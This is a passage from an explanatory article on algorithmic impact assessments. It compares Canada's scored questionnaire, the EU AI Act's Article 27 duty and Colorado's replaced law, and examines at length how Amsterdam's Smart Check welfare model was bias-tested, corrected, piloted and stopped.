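The weights are questionable too. A system that got every point for its impact on people and for the type of decision, but none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36 per cent, which is only Level II. A real system with such serious effects would probably get points elsewhere, such as for using personal data. Still, the questionnaire gives slightly more weight to the data than to the effects on people.

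A department can also ignore the procedure. Selbst mentions doubts about how often departments complete the assessment when they should, and cites a 2021 newspaper report that Canada's defence department had sidestepped the rules.

### A narrower duty in Europe

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations that use high-risk AI. It supplements the maker's conformity assessment, because the maker may not know who will use the system or on whom. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The call-centre employer, an ordinary private company, would not have to assess its hiring tool, but a city council using the same tool would.

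The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system, what the organisation will do if something goes wrong and how people can complain. It sends the results to a supervisory authority, and a public body normally must also enter a summary in an EU database.

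Unlike Canada's tool, Article 27 has no score, so a worrying answer doesn't automatically trigger peer review or a human decision. The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment either. An organisation may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one done by the system's maker. That saves work, but it could repeat a weakness of New York's bias audits, where many employers relied on one vendor's pooled results. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other postponed rules for these uses.

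### Colorado drops its assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required annual impact assessments from private employers too, but it never took effect. The state legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then asked a court to block it, and the attorney general held off enforcing it while the court considered the request, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

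On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that omits the assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the replacement also drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

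The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which start on 1 January 2027. If the call-centre employer rejected an applicant in Colorado, it would have 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. She could ask it to correct false data about her and have a person reconsider the decision. The tool's developer would have to tell the employer the tool's purpose, the kinds of data it was trained on and its known limitations. Both companies would have to keep records for at least three years.

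The state was still drafting detailed rules in October 2026, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another year before the rules applied. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that companies could not plan with any certainty around the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

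A human review may help a rejected applicant more than a document in the employer's files. But she can request one only after the tool has counted against her, and only if she knows something is wrong. No one is required to check before launch whether the tool will reject a whole group of people like her.

### What Amsterdam did before launch

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, Smart Check, is a good test of prior assessment because the city did much more than fill in a form. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the model together. The city hoped the model would flag fewer applicants than its caseworkers did but find more of the applications with errors. It forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025),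 the magazine's story as republished by the Pulitzer Center.

The city assessed the risks to human rights and considered whether staff might trust the software too readily. It consulted its data protection officer, a commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included people on welfare and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the project.

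Two months later, the first bias test showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, a comparison organisations rarely make, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

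The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the model's bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants among people whose applications had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

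Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned officials that the correction might not protect people who belonged to several groups at once. A model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women. He also objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others, a problem that no change in the weights could fix.

### What only the pilot revealed

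The pilot ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, which turned out to be biased against women and Dutch nationals instead.

The sample was small, so some of the new bias could have been chance. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a rate 22 per cent higher for women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in thirty.

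Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead, and later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

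Some of what went wrong was foreseeable. Cases that deserved investigation were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, so the city could have predicted that the model would flag too many people. It could then have raised the score that triggered an investigation, which Lighthouse Reports thinks would have been an easy fix.

The reversal of the bias is different because nobody has explained it, even afterwards. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* explains that assessments made before a system is used have to rely on tests, design records and experience with similar systems, whereas later ones can study what the system caused. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, goes further in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, saying that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred.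 Amsterdam's experience only partly supports her, since the first test caught a bias before the model had affected anyone.

The pilot worked as a safeguard because it was short, the city measured the results, and an official was willing to act on them. It still exposed people to investigations in which officials could demand bank statements or visit their homes. Ending the pilot didn't end discrimination, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own test had found to be biased. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

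### Who chooses which impacts count?

An assessor can't measure every harm, so someone has to choose what to measure. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that an "impact" is only a stand-in for the harm people suffer. For example, an environmental assessor measures how much a factory would pollute a river rather than how many people would fall ill. The stand-in can be a poor one, and people with little power usually have the least say in choosing it.

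Much can depend on the choice of fairness measure. Amsterdam decided to compare the share of each whole group that its model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also calculated three other measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
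| Share wrongly flagged among people who didn't warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent worse off on the city's measure. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing to warrant investigation was 70 per cent more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. On the final measure, Dutch applicants were worse off.

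The city's measure can hide unfairness to innocent people. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 800 people in the first and 400 in the second don't warrant investigation. If the model wrongly flags 100 people in each group, the city's measure is 10 per cent for both. But an innocent person's risk of being flagged is 12.5 per cent in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which is a serious reason for its choice, but a different assessor could reasonably have chosen another measure.

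The city also chose which groups to compare. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than others, and that the correction for nationality widened this gap. The city had the data to discover this before the pilot, but a spokesperson said its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. That analysis would have satisfied a law that required a bias test without naming the groups.

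### Assessing yourself

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment makes an organisation accountable only if someone else can judge it and demand changes. An organisation that judges its own assessment can gradually decide for itself what the law means, and may end up merely confirming that it did one. The Participation Council judged Smart Check independently but could not stop the project. City council members, who had political power, learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

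Their example of a weak assessment is Facebook's 2018 study, with the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, of its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Critics accused Facebook of helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority, about 650,000 of whom had fled to Bangladesh. The report listed effects on abstract rights such as security and privacy but didn't mention the refugee crisis. Facebook did remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military, partly because of the report and partly because of public pressure. Because this assessment came after the harm, it can't show what an earlier one would have achieved, but it does show that a study can follow an accepted method and still leave out the worst of what happened.

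Critics called Canada's yes-or-no questionnaire shallow because it didn't require departments to explain how a system worked. The current version asks about more risks, and the answers determine what a department must do, so it is more than a formality. But departments still score their own systems, and at Level I nobody has to review the score before launch.

Hiring an outside assessor might not help much. Selbst expects professional assessors to depend on the companies they assess and to seek a reputation for being friendly to them, a problem platform auditors in Europe already have.

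### The case for writing it down

Selbst accepts most of these criticisms. He distinguishes two aims of an impact assessment. The first is to make developers consider social effects early, and the second is to record what they decided and why. He expects companies to do badly at the first in the short term, because they want to make money and avoid liability. A company that fears a lawsuit may not want to write down that its tool could discriminate.

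The second aim doesn't need full compliance, because lawmakers can learn which design choices cause which problems even if only some companies keep honest records. Selbst suggests that regulators learn how developers work and ask for documents at natural pauses in a project, when developers can most easily supply them. He also hopes that the habit of documenting will spread until companies need less enforcement. Colorado abandoned its assessments before anyone could test that prediction there.

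Metcalf and colleagues agree that a company's study of its own system is better than none. A simple question asked early can sometimes be enough, such as why the Dutch childcare benefits model used citizenship, but only if someone who can change the system reads the answer.

Amsterdam provides better evidence for the value of records. When Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents, the city handed them over at once, whereas the organisation had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' data, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that the reporters know of. Through these tests, they found a bias against parents that the city had missed.

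The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of the results it sent differed from those in its published bias report. The reporters found no sign that anyone had tampered with the figures, but they had to trust the officials who ran the tests. The city could have made its work easier to check by saving the exact split and publishing a cryptographic commitment to it before the first bias test.
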